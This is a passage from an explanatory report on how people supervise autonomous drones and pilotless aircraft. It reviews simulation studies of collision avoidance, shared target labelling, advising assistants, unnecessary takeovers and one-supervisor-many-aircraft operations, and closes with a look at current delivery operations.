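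A small drone can carry only a small radar, whose shorter range gives the pilot less time to avoid other aircraft. In a related simulation, NASA (2020) found that pilots' performance did not decline until the sensor range fell to two nautical miles, which gave them less warning. NASA recommended a minimum range of 2.5 nautical miles (about 4.6 kilometres) so that a human has time to avoid a conflict. The head-on example assumed detection at one kilometre, less than a quarter of that range.

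### When the aircraft avoids traffic by itself

A computer that prepares a manoeuvre could also carry it out. Smith, Rorie and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR* with 12 helicopter pilots in a simulated electric air taxi. The pilots were on board and could see out of the window, so the experiment is only a contrast to supervision from the ground. Each pilot flew ten encounters by hand and ten in which the aircraft automatically followed the advisory within one second. In the automatic encounters, pilots could take over by moving the control stick.

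Automatic avoidance made no difference to objective performance. The pilots responded within five seconds to every advisory they followed, and no encounter ended in a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

Automation had little chance to do better in this test. Both conditions used the same advisories, which typically come about 30 seconds before the closest approach, so saving a few seconds made little difference. The pilots faced one intruder at a time and had no controller to talk to. They had been told to ignore the earlier cautions and wait for the advisory, so they were ready for it. A remote pilot with other work, a delayed link and a short-range radar might benefit much more from automation.

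Pilots sometimes refused an advisory, most often because they judged themselves too low to keep descending. Such disagreements can be useful because they draw on information other than the traffic data. A supervisor on the ground would need a terrain display to make the same judgement, and an engineer could instead feed that terrain data to the software.

Slightly more of the helicopter pilots preferred the automatic version than the manual one. The 16 remote pilots in NASA's earlier study were less keen, giving automatic execution an average of 2.5 on a five-point scale, and most challenged it in interviews (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2020, *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting*). They wanted the authority to stop an undesirable manoeuvre, although some would accept automatic execution if the pilot approved it first. Unlike the helicopter pilots, they were judging a feature they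 had not tried in the study.

Remote pilots may welcome specific advice. Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026), in *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, showed nine professional remote pilots videos of two displays. One marked headings to avoid, and the other proposed a complete route around the traffic. Eight preferred the complete route, and one had no preference.

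However, the videos favoured the route. In the clips that showed headings to avoid, a simulated pilot repeatedly turned away from the other aircraft and then back towards it as soon as the display allowed, whereas a real pilot might have made one larger turn. The route planner also relied on both aircraft sharing their intended routes, which a drone can't expect every light aircraft to do.

### Advice, consent and veto

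A person has only seconds to decide how to avoid a collision, but usually has longer to identify what a drone has photographed, and might be expected to contribute more to that task. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues varied how much of the identification the machine did in a simulated military search.

Four drones flew themselves along possible convoy routes and photographed soldiers. Participants had to make sure that each soldier was correctly marked as friendly, enemy or neutral, and then choose a route free of enemies. Everyone flew four five-minute missions, one with each division of work:

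- *Manual:* the drones found the targets, and the person labelled them.
- *Advice:* a drone also suggested a label, but the person had to select one from a menu.
- *Consent:* the drone's label was already selected, and the person confirmed or changed it.
- *Veto:* the drone labelled the target and filed it as solved, and the person could go back and change the label.

Advice and consent are collaborative decisions, and veto is a supervised automatic one. In each mission, the drones missed two of 26 targets. When they did the labelling, they got two of the other 24 wrong.

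| Average of 41 participants | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (NASA Task Load Index) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto gave significantly better identification, lower workload and less stress than manual and advice, but did not differ significantly from each other on any of these measures. Rebensky and colleagues nevertheless favoured consent, because participants using veto left more wrong labels uncorrected and found fewer of the targets that the drones had missed. There were too few route choices to show which of the two was better, since one more mistake under consent would have made it equal to veto.

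Advice and consent gave people the same information and the same authority, yet people did four percentage points better with consent. The main practical difference was that consent set the menu to the drone's answer in advance. With a target about every 12 seconds, the time this saved gave people more chance to look for mistakes. Some of consent's advantage may therefore come from less clicking rather than from a different division of judgement. The wording also differed slightly, and people may be more inclined to doubt a drone that "thinks" a soldier is friendly than one that has "marked" him as friendly.

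The analysis excluded six people whose trust ratings or numbers of manual photographs were far from the average. Such people may be unusual, but a real operator would employ some of them, and very high or low trust is likely to affect how well someone supervises.

### An assistant that tells the supervisor what to do next

Advice can also help people decide where to direct their attention. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, built an assistant for a single operator using six simulated drones to search for missing people. The drones scanned the area autonomously and used image recognition to find possible victims. When the software's confidence in a detection was high enough, the drone stopped and waited for the operator to approve or reject it. The operator also dealt with malfunctions, read intelligence messages and could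 adjust the drones' height, speed and detection thresholds.

To train the assistant, Barr and colleagues first recorded people doing the task without it. They altered these recordings slightly, for example by inserting a change of settings, and simulated what would have followed. This gave them about 1,000 artificial missions, from which a machine-learning model learned to predict the longer-term value of an action. During a live mission, the assistant listed the actions available, estimated the value of each and showed the best three to the operator, who could ignore them.

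Forty people took part in two batches. Only the second batch used the assistant, flying two 20-minute missions with it and two without. With the assistant, they found 20 per cent more targets and the drones scanned 26.2 per cent more of the area. Workload was about the same, at 57.5 with the assistant and 58.9 without. The increase in area is the firmer result, with a p-value of 0.002. The p-value for the extra targets was 0.04 on a one-sided test, which counts only an improvement as evidence, and would be about 0.08 on a two-sided test.

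The assistant seems to have helped by reminding people of useful actions they tended to neglect. People changed search settings or an area's difficulty rating 6.75 times per mission with the assistant and 2.25 times without it. Its advice drew attention to an option they might not have considered, whereas the military search gave people a suggested label to check on a target they already had to examine.

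Unlike the assistant, the operator could also interpret intelligence messages, which could make one area more promising than another. But the drones had to wait for human approval in every condition, so the experiment cannot show whether better image recognition would have made the operator unnecessary.

### Losing track, and taking over for nothing

Automation may improve results while the person understands less of what is happening. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues tested 28 non-pilots aged 19 to 35 in the simulated cabin of a surveillance aircraft. The participants played analysts on board, so this experiment also differs from supervision from the ground. They had to identify ships while an automated pilot flew the aircraft, which took damage if it came within range of an enemy ship's weapons.

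In one version, the automated pilot followed a fixed search pattern and the analyst had to steer it around enemy ships. In the other, it avoided them by itself, using a method called a *control barrier function*. Let *h* be a number that is positive outside a ship's weapons range and zero at its edge. At every moment the computer chooses the control command closest to the planned one that also satisfies

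*rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)*

where α is a function that shrinks to zero as *h* does. The aircraft can approach quickly from far away, must slow its approach near the edge, and cannot cross it. With several ships, the command must satisfy this condition for each one. If their ranges overlap or they close in, no such command may exist.

With few ships, there was little damage whether avoidance was automatic or participants steered around the ships themselves. With many ships, automatic avoidance reduced damage and made results much more consistent, but missions took longer. The middle half of participants' overall scores spanned 0.057 with automatic avoidance and 0.163 without it.

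The method sometimes failed to find a safe command when there were many ships. The automated pilot then flew on towards the weapons without warning, and participants who did not step in took damage. Bainbridge's recommendation that automatic systems should "fail obviously" applies here. An alarm that sounded whenever the calculation had no solution would have been simple to add and could have alerted participants when they needed to take over.

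In the busy missions, 70.3 per cent of participants passed a question about the situation when they had to steer around ships, compared with 44.4 per cent when the aircraft avoided them. This large drop may partly reflect a harder question rather than a loss of situation awareness. The example given for the first condition asked how many red targets had appeared, while the one for the second asked which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. Eye tracking showed that people looked at the control station just as much in both conditions, so checking only where supervisors are looking could miss a real loss of awareness.

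People can also intervene when they should not. Andersson and Othman (2026) measured this with 33 participants in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. They varied the autonomy of a ground vehicle, with a drone scouting about ten seconds ahead of it. Participants watched videos from both. In one condition, the ground vehicle stopped at a possible obstacle and prompted the participant to choose between letting it continue and taking over. In the other, it stopped briefly and drove on, and the participant could not intervene.

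In the scenes that Andersson and Othman analysed, the road was always clear when the vehicle arrived, but in half of them the drone's earlier picture showed a truck or fallen logs blocking it. Each participant made four decisions in each condition. Participants took over in 10 of 132 decisions (7.6 per cent) when the drone's picture showed a clear road, and in 42 of 132 (31.8 per cent) when it showed an obstacle.

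All 52 takeovers were unnecessary, so the count directly measures mistaken interventions, which are hard to identify in real flights. The rates might be lower in practice, because the scene ended as soon as participants decided and they never had to drive. A takeover on a clear road might also cause only a short delay, which could be worth accepting to avoid a crash.

An outdated picture is a particular problem for people who depend on a link. Several participants were unsure when the drone had taken its picture, and one wanted the display to show how old the picture was. Andersson and Othman added this to their design recommendations.

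Participants felt more responsible when the vehicle asked for help, rating their responsibility at 3.9 out of 7 compared with 2.9 when it didn't, and reported no more mental workload. They also rated the vehicle as less reliable when it asked for help, although the scenes were the same. An operator who relied on such ratings might remove a useful request for help because it made the vehicle seem less reliable.

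### Does the team beat the machine alone?

A person and a machine working together can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the machine alone. An experiment can detect this only if it tests the person alone, the machine alone, and both together. None of the experiments above measured performance in all three conditions.

| Study | Participants | What the study compared | Machine alone? |
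|---|---|---|---|
| Monk and colleagues | 16 remote pilots | Two displays with the same alerts | No |
| Smith and colleagues (2023) | 12 helicopter pilots, on board | Manual and automatic avoidance | No, pilots could override it |
| Stroeve and colleagues | 9 remote pilots | Two kinds of advice, shown on video | No |
| Rebensky and colleagues | 41 people, more than half with no drone experience | Four ways to share labelling | No, but a rough estimate is possible |
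| Barr and colleagues | 40 people, mostly technology workers or students | Search with and without an assistant | No, a person approved every target |
| Agbeyibor and colleagues | 28 non-pilots, on board | Fixed route and automatic avoidance | No, analysts could reroute the aircraft |
| Andersson and Othman | 33 people | Requests for help and no intervention | Yes, but on fixed videos with no performance to compare |

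A true person-alone condition is missing too. Even in the "manual" military search, the drones flew themselves and found most of the targets.

In that search, the drones would have labelled 22 of 26 targets correctly, or 84.6 per cent, if nobody had intervened in the veto condition. People who did the labelling themselves scored 84.3 per cent, and the consent and veto teams scored about 89 per cent. The teams therefore seem to have done better than either people or drones alone, by roughly one target per mission. No statistical test supports the comparison with the drones, but it is the best sign in these experiments that collaboration can improve accuracy.

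The result depends on how accurate the experimenters chose to make the drones. Let *a* be the share of decisions that the machine gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its correct decisions that the person spoils. Then

*team accuracy = a + (1 − a)c − as*

The person and machine together make more correct decisions than the machine alone only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *as*, where *a* is the share of decisions the machine gets right, *c* is the share of its errors the person corrects, and *s* is the share of its correct decisions the person spoils. Suppose the machine is right 92 per cent of the time and the person corrects half of its errors. The person then fixes four decisions in every 100, so the team does better than the machine alone as long as the person spoils fewer than about 4.3 per cent of the correct ones. If the machine is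 right 99 per cent of the time and the person still corrects half of its errors, that limit falls to about 0.5 per cent.

Participants in the Chalmers experiment overruled a correct vehicle 7.6 per cent of the time even when all the information agreed. At that rate, a person supervising a machine with 92 per cent accuracy would have to catch seven of every eight errors for the team to match the machine alone. With a 99 per cent accurate machine, the team would be less accurate than the machine alone even if the person caught every error. But these comparisons count all errors equally. If missing an obstacle is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop, a cautious supervisor can be worth having even if they lower the team's accuracy.

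Experiments in other fields do test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than the better of the person and the AI alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

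There were two important exceptions. Combinations of person and AI performed worse in tasks that involved making a decision but significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. They also outperformed both the person and the AI working alone when the person was the better of the two, but fell short when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that someone who is good at a task can also tell when to ignore the machine.

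Most supervision of drones is decision-making, so the first exception rarely applies. The second suggests giving each decision to whichever of the person or the AI is better at it. A person probably should check possible victims when the image recognition often mistakes rocks for people, but probably should not choose the direction of a last-second turn. As AI improves, there will be more tasks that it does better alone and where a human partner tends to reduce performance. The experiments in the analysis ended in mid-2023, and AI has improved enormously since then, so the average is a poor guide to current systems. But that improvement is no reason to expect that people have become better at overruling AI.

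Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found signs of publication bias in their meta-analysis, and the experiments it covered varied widely in design. An average over many ordinary cases also gives little weight to the rare rescue that may justify having a supervisor.

### Students, short missions and frequent failures

The people in these experiments often had little in common with working supervisors. In the military search, participants were 24 years old on average, and 54 per cent had never flown a drone. Their training consisted of a slideshow, usually about ten minutes long, and a three-minute practice mission. A professional might spot more errors and make fewer unnecessary takeovers, so such experiments may underestimate what a supervisor can add. NASA's remote pilots had more than 16,000 hours of uncrewed flight between them, but each flew one large aircraft, which is quite different from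 watching a fleet of small ones.

Short missions probably push the results the other way. The military missions lasted five minutes, the Chalmers missions about ten and the rescue searches 20. All were shorter than the half hour after which attention tends to fade when little happens. NASA's sessions lasted 45 minutes, but a planned encounter came every seven or eight minutes on average, so pilots had little time to get bored.

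The failure rate was even less realistic. In each of the three conditions where the drones did the labelling, four drones flew for five minutes, a third of a flight hour in total, and made four mistakes, or 12 per flight hour. The experimenters had also told participants that the drones would be right only about 90 per cent of the time, so participants knew there were mistakes to find.

Experimenters have a practical reason for making failures so common: rarer ones would take too long to study. Suppose a fleet's software mishandles one event in every 10,000 flight hours and each person supervises 20 aircraft. One such event would then occur for every 500 hours of supervision. Observing 30 would take 15,000 hours, or more than nine people working full time for a year, and comparing two ways of dividing the decision would take twice that.

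## Simulations of one supervisor with several aircraft

Most of these experiments gave each person a single aircraft, but companies want one supervisor to look after several. According to Lacher (2025), in *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations*, this spreads one person's wages over more flights, and the lower costs could open air travel to more people and let companies grow faster. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* lists the limited supply of pilots and growing demand for air cargo among NASA's reasons for studying remote supervision.

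Researchers mostly test m:N operations in simulators, where they can schedule emergencies without endangering anyone. They time how long supervisors take to respond, count the tasks they miss and ask them to rate their workload. To check situation awareness, they interrupt with questions, such as whether the supervisor expects to pause the operation in the next few minutes. These measures can conflict, because a supervisor who has missed a problem may report a low workload.

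### Rerouting several drones at once

A sudden airspace closure can disrupt many deliveries at once. In *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* (2022), Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues simulated such closures for NASA and asked participants to reroute every affected drone. They varied how many drones each closure affected and whether software helped with the new routes.

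With the software's help, participants responded faster, flew more efficient detours and reported significantly lower workload. They almost always kept the drones out of the closed airspace even without it, so it had little room to make the flights safer. High terrain caused more trouble because participants often had to send a drone several versions of its new route, whereas a simple sideways detour usually took one.

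Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, participants took part remotely and told a researcher in the laboratory how to operate the controls. Each response time therefore includes the time participants spent giving the instruction and the time the researcher took to carry it out. Describing a route presumably takes more words than accepting one the software has drawn, so this arrangement may have exaggerated the time automation saved.

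### From four aircraft to ten

NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia built ground control software called MPATH to study remote supervision. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station* (Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues) describes two early trials. In one trial, six operators each completed 17 simulated flights. In the other, seven operators flew real drones while observers in the field kept the aircraft in sight. The operators loaded flight plans, launched the drones, and watched them reroute around traffic and land.

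Operators rated the software highly for usability and slightly lower for the quality of its information. One likely reason is that the drones could not send down data about what their avoidance and emergency-landing programs were doing. Each operator controlled only one aircraft at a time, so these ratings give little evidence of how many a person could manage.

The Langley team then simulated the supervision of several aircraft. Aerospace America reported that operators said they could not monitor all the aircraft at once and wanted automation to handle the routine work so they could concentrate on problems. When the team showed the operators still pictures of a display with ten aircraft, they worried about the amount of information. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new display.

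Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who heard the results presented, took them as the first practical indication of a limit, at about four aircraft. That seems too strong, since the operators gave opinions on a mock-up and nobody measured their performance with ten aircraft. Politowicz told the magazine that the number depends on what the operator has to do.

Langley's later Multi Operator Technology Assessment (MOTA) also gave each pilot one aircraft. In *Uncrewed Aerial System Traffic Management Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, Petty and Ghatas had five pilots in two control rooms share the same simulated airspace for five 40-minute scenarios. Two scenarios were routine. In the third, a pilot had to order an emergency landing across a colleague's route. In the fourth, a drone had to return home at once, with a restricted area in the way. The fifth combined both emergencies. Onboard software steered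 the drones around the restricted area and away from each other. The pilots answered questions about their workload and situation awareness.

MOTA can show how one aircraft's emergency affects nearby aircraft. In an m:N operation, the same supervisor might be responsible for both the drone in trouble and the drones that have to avoid it.

Two details of the ground station also suggest why adding aircraft is hard. Trainees had found it difficult to spot failing motors, the kind of hidden fault that Bainbridge warned about, so NASA added a display of the signals going to each motor. The simulated drone had eight motors, so a supervisor with ten such drones would have 80 readings to watch. Pilots had to switch the avoidance software on after leaving the launch area and off before landing. With ten drones at different stages of flight, keeping track of which ones had it switched on would be a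 substantial task.

### Seventy-six drones and one pilot

Wing's pilots showed no measurable increase in workload when they supervised about 76 simulated drones in the air instead of about 30. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, a joint study by Oregon State University and Wing, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) had six of the company's pilots supervise simulated deliveries around Dallas. Each pilot completed two one-hour sessions, the first with the smaller number of drones and the second with the larger. In every session, one crewed aircraft approached, two more approached later, and near the end the weather became bad enough that the pilot was supposed to pause all deliveries.

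The researchers estimated workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, eye movements, muscle activity and speech. They counted 20 to 59 as normal and 60 or above as overload. They had also predicted workload with a computer model before comparing the results.

| | 10 launch sites, fewer drones | 24 launch sites, fewer drones | 24 launch sites, more drones |
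|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average number of drones in flight | 27.3 | 30.7 | 76.3 |
| Workload predicted by the model | 77.8 | 77.8 | 91.8 |
| Workload estimated from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload as pilots rated it | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |

The model assumed that workload rises with the logarithm of the number of drones:

*w = a(1 + r ln n)*

Here *w* is the workload, *n* is the number of drones, *a* is the workload of monitoring one drone, and *r* sets how quickly workload grows. With *r* at 0.5, the value Adams and colleagues chose, going from 29 drones to 76 should raise workload by about 18 per cent. The sensors recorded no such rise, and the workload they measured was less than half what the model predicted.

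Adams and colleagues wrote that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more aircraft make pilots perform worse. The order of the sessions makes this conclusion doubtful. Every pilot had the larger fleet second, when they already knew what to expect, and many said the opening minutes had felt harder because they didn't yet know. Practice could have reduced workload by as much as the extra drones increased it. Giving half the pilots the larger fleet first would have separated the two effects.

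Still, the result is plausible because Wing's pilots rarely deal with drones one at a time. When looking at the displays, they spent 71 per cent of the time on a map of crewed aircraft, and their main decision was whether to pause the whole operation. Pausing takes one command, whether 30 drones are flying or 76. Fan-out is calculated on the assumption that each aircraft takes up some of the supervisor's time. Langley's operators load flight plans and follow each drone, so ten aircraft could easily overwhelm them even though a Wing pilot copes with 76.

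The weather change was harder to notice, since it appeared only as new text in an airport weather report. Most of the pilots knew roughly when the report would update, but some still took a while to notice, and a few had not paused deliveries when the researchers questioned them two minutes or more after the change. Wing's pilots normally have live weather tools, which the simulation replaced with a text slide, so they may do better at work. An alarm for wind or cloud beyond the permitted limits would also be easy to add.

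### Trust and handing over tasks

Wing has largely settled which tasks its software performs, but some systems let the supervisor choose. In *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people hand more tasks to the software as their fleet grows and they get busier. The ten participants each held a US drone pilot certificate or had at least ten hours' experience with drones.

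Participants watched videos of 6 and of 12 drones making deliveries. After each stage, they marked how they would want it done on a scale from 0 (manual only) to 100 (automation only). They also rated their workload, their trust in the automation and their confidence in doing the task themselves.

On average, participants preferred automation at every stage, with mean scores from 66 for the delivery to 84 for take-off and cruise and for the return, though the preference was not statistically significant for the delivery. The average preference was 77 with twice as many drones, compared with 72, and the workload score was 10.3, compared with 8.8, but neither difference was significant (*p* = 0.38 and *p* = 0.061). Trust predicted the preference for automating take-off and cruise, delivery, and return. Workload and self-confidence did not predict the preference at any stage.

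If this holds in practice, a busy supervisor who distrusts the software may keep doing tasks by hand, while one who trusts it may hand them over even with ample time to do them. But the evidence is weak. Participants didn't have to do the work, so they may have misjudged how busy they would be. Some said six drones were already too many, and one put the cutoff at four. The study's statistical power was between 0.11 and 0.67, so it could easily have missed a real effect of workload. The regressions also treated each person's two ratings as separate data points, which makes the link with trust seem more certain than it is.

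It might be better not to leave the choice entirely to the supervisor. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues in which some participants had to monitor the engines by hand for ten minutes midway through. These participants later caught significantly more automation errors than those whose engine monitoring was automatic throughout.

### Who has to talk to whom

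NASA convened a working group of officials, companies and academics to identify barriers to m:N operations. DRONELIFE's *NASA Working Group Targets Autonomous Multi-Aircraft UAS Operations* (2026) and Commercial UAV News both reported a finding from the group's July 2025 meeting that communication requirements affect workload and performance more than the number of drones does.

According to the *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) by Aptima, the research company that runs the meetings, Julie Adams presented the Wing study and then compared three kinds of operation. She concluded that communication drove the changes in workload and performance. The working group did not test this conclusion itself.

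The Wing simulation could not test Adams's conclusion either, because the pilots did not have to talk to staff at the launch sites. Speech contributed less than one point to a workload of about 29, and most of that came from answering the researchers' questions. The study fits the conclusion, since adding drones made little difference when pilots hardly had to talk. A direct test would vary both the number of drones and the amount of radio traffic.

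Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a wildfire simulation in which the operator must listen to the "air boss", who coordinates the uncrewed aircraft at the fire, and repeat each instruction over the radio. While adjusting one drone's path to avoid a collision, the operator hears the air boss again but cannot take in the command.

Software can handle some of this coordination. In a study at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, one remote supervisor managed several drones on a rescue mission after a hurricane, using a traffic-management tool to share the airspace. Braun (2025) explained in *Lessons Learned* that the same laboratory had earlier simulated fires and package deliveries with only one company flying. In a related simulation, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues (2024) explored a software assistant for one operator of several firefighting drones.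 Braun presented the hurricane study as a source of lessons about working with the traffic tool, not as a test of how many drones one person can handle.

### The air traffic control bottleneck

Operators of small drones flying near the ground seldom need to speak to air traffic control. Larger uncrewed aircraft mostly fly under instrument flight rules, so controllers keep them apart from other traffic and give instructions by voice. Each controller looks after a block of airspace, called a sector, which has its own radio frequency. A supervisor with three aircraft in three sectors may therefore have three controllers talking at once.

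Lacher's white paper, which collects ideas from a subgroup of the working group, describes what could go wrong. The supervisor might miss an instruction, answer for the wrong aircraft or lose track of the traffic around each one. Controllers might leave larger gaps between aircraft to allow for late replies, which would affect other flights. When two drones need help at once, one can sometimes hover until the supervisor is free, but a controller with a busy sector cannot wait that long for a reply.

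Existing m:N flights mostly avoid the problem. UST Media reported that the experimental ones in the US were mainly around Dallas, in airspace where they did not routinely have to talk to controllers. The subgroup discussed four ways to go further:

- *Flying without controllers' separation.* Sensors, shared flight plans and automatic avoidance would replace the eyes of a pilot flying under visual rules. Regulators would first need proof that this technology is as safe.
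- *Pre-approved areas.* Controllers would open little-used parts of the airspace around airports, and software would approve each flight. The US already approves small drones near airports in a similar way, below 400 feet.
- *Switching between one aircraft and several.* An aircraft could leave a busy airport with its own remote pilot, who talks to the controllers, and join a shared fleet once it reaches quieter airspace.
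- *One supervisor per sector.* The supervisor would look after all of the company's aircraft in a single sector and hand each one to a colleague when it leaves.

The last option keeps voice control, and two controllers can't call the same supervisor at once because each supervisor listens to only one. But the company would need a supervisor for every sector on the route, even the quiet ones. Controllers also split and merge sectors during the day, and may divert an aircraft into a sector where the company has nobody on duty.

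Flying without controllers would remove much more of the talking. It would also give software the separation decisions that a controller and a pilot now settle by radio. The white paper does not recommend any of the four options and says it does not represent a consensus of the working group.

The subgroup also suggested giving an aircraft its own pilot in an emergency. Somebody then has to take over either the aircraft in trouble or all of the others. Langley plans to hand over the "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person can concentrate on it, according to Aptima. That needs only one handover, but the new pilot may not know what led up to the problem. The original pilot would know if they kept the troubled aircraft, but the nine healthy ones would then have to be handed over.

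Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told the July 2025 meeting that adding a second operator had caused confusion in some operations where the two operators' roles were unclear. Participants also noted that discussion had focused more on the ratio of people to aircraft than on how several supervisors should work together.

Research on detect and avoid has a similar gap. *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that NASA's early research, which produced detailed requirements for displays and alerts, assumed no more than one aircraft per pilot. A pilot who can respond to a collision advisory in under three seconds with one aircraft may be much slower with several, if the advisory concerns one they were not looking at.

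### Three air taxis on Bay Area routes

Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing a pilotless air taxi, tested an m:N operation that does include controllers. On 15 July 2026, Wisk (2026) announced that it had completed a simulation with NASA in which one supervisor oversaw three aircraft. The aircraft flew among conventional traffic on instrument routes between two airports in the San Francisco Bay Area, Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin.

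The supervisors worked at Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View, and the controllers at NASA's simulated airport tower nearby. Controllers used their existing tools and procedures and spoke directly with the supervisors in routine and emergency scenarios, as the trade publication AIN (2026) also reported. The teams measured the supervisors' situation awareness and how quickly they replied to calls and completed tasks. They measured workload with NASA's Task Load Index and the Bedford scale, which rates a person's spare mental capacity.

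These are the right things to measure, but Wisk and NASA do not appear to have published any numerical results. Wisk says that the simulation "substantiates the feasibility" of one supervisor for three aircraft, but its announcement doesn't give a response time, a workload score or the number of supervisors who took part. AVweb's report has no figures either.

The most useful figures would be the share of calls that supervisors missed or answered late with three aircraft, compared with one. It would also help to know how often the three aircraft were in different sectors, because aircraft following each other between two airports in the same region might share a controller for much of the way, which would be easier than talking to three controllers. Results from the worst scenarios matter more than averages, because emergencies are the main reason for an air taxi to have a supervisor.

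### Calculating the effect of exceptions

No simulator session can cover every combination of problems, so the working group's Interventions and Exceptions subgroup is trying to calculate their effects. It writes the ratio as *m:E:N*, where *E* stands for exceptions, the unusual events that may need a person. By July 2025, the subgroup had classified exceptions by seven characteristics and was preparing to simulate how they accumulate. DRONELIFE reported in February 2026 that the working group, by then renamed the Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations Working Group, was building such tools to check safety before the FAA certifies an operation.

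The subgroup plans to combine queueing theory with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. A simple version might work like this:

1. For each aircraft in an imaginary shift, the computer draws random times at which exceptions occur.
2. It draws how long the supervisor needs for each one, and how long the aircraft can wait.
3. It puts the exceptions in a queue, perhaps with the most urgent first, and records every deadline that the supervisor misses.
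4. It repeats the shift thousands of times with different numbers of aircraft and supervisors.

Such a model would estimate the probability of missing an urgent problem for each combination of *m* and *N*. It could also compare remedies, such as a second supervisor and software that resolves half of the exceptions by itself.

The simulation's results would depend on its input data, and the subgroup had not yet included how likely each exception is. The rates of rare exceptions are especially hard to estimate. If an exception occurs once in 10,000 flight hours, researchers need about 100 occurrences, or a million flight hours, to estimate its rate to within roughly 20 per cent. Probably only operators fly enough to supply such figures, and their records would also have to include exceptions that the software resolved without anybody noticing.

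The model would also need human data, including the full spread of response times, not just the average. Researchers would have to measure how those times change when the supervisor is already busy, how often supervisors choose the wrong response, and how long they take to resume an interrupted task. Existing simulations could supply some of these figures if their organisers published the individual timings.

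### Rare failures, long shifts and shared causes

The number of trials limits what even a perfect performance in a simulator can show. Each of the six Wing pilots faced one change of weather per session, or 12 in total. Even if supervisors responded late in 22 per cent of cases, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that all 12 responses would be prompt (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Showing with 95 per cent confidence that supervisors respond late less than 1 per cent of the time would take about 300 trials with no late responses.

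Those trials should also take place after hours in which nothing happens. The Wing sessions lasted an hour, and half of their ten-minute segments contained a planned event. Even so, among pilots with 24 launch sites and the smaller fleet, estimated workload fell from 34.2 in the first quiet segment to 24.5 in the third, 40 minutes later. Another fall of that size would have taken it to about 15, and the researchers classed workload below 20 as underload. The pilots may only have been settling in, but an hour is too short to tell. Running 300 trials with one change of weather per eight-hour shift would take 300 shifts.

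Some simulations include a problem that affects many aircraft at once. Sadler and colleagues closed part of the airspace, and Adams and colleagues simulated bad weather across the whole delivery area. In both cases the supervisor's equipment kept working, and in the Wing study a single command was the right response for every drone.

Other shared causes would disable the equipment that the supervisor needs. Participants in the working group listed hacking and failures of the command link, satellite navigation, detect and avoid, software and the operations centre. If the ground station freezes, a supervisor with 76 drones may lose touch with all of them, and a colleague using the same software may have the same problem. To test this, researchers would have to make the displays and links fail during a session and check whether the aircraft could land safely without human help.

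## How civil drone fleets and pilotless aircraft are supervised today

In *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, Blanks describes an office much like an air traffic control centre. Wing's remote pilots follow flights on screens there, monitor the weather and other aircraft, and respond to alerts. The flights may be in Virginia or Texas, and the pilots have no joysticks and no live video from the drones. If a drone needs moving on its charging pad, Wing sends somebody who works in that delivery area.

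Blanks, writing for Wing, says that individual flights need no human interaction. This is consistent with the simulation in which the main decision for the company's pilots was whether to pause the whole operation.

Flytrex requires its pilots to hold an FAA drone certificate and trains them for several weeks so they can take over a drone if necessary, according to a Newsroom America summary. The summary also describes Trevor Wischnewsky as coordinating traffic with rival companies' drones, but GovTech explains that software does most of this before take-off. Flytrex reported nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month with other operators in a company release, sUAS News' *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026). That is more than 300 a day, far too many to arrange by telephone, so Wischnewsky presumably monitors the software and steps in if it fails.

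### Four commands and a parachute

UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone airline, makes deliveries with the M2, a quadcopter built by Matternet. The FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023) summarises the airline's plan to move its pilots to a control centre in Kentucky. The pilot can give the drone four commands: hold, reverse course, resume and emergency land. Nobody on the crew can alter the route, which planners have already checked for nearby airports, military training routes, helicopter traffic and places to land in an emergency.

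A ground radar looks for other aircraft, and the pilot's display shows each one as an icon that changes colour:

1. Blue means that the radar has detected an aircraft.
2. White means that the aircraft is heading for the zone around the drone where alerts begin.
3. Yellow, with a spoken "caution, caution", means that it is inside that zone but should stay far enough away.
4. Red, with "warning, warning", means that it will probably come too close.

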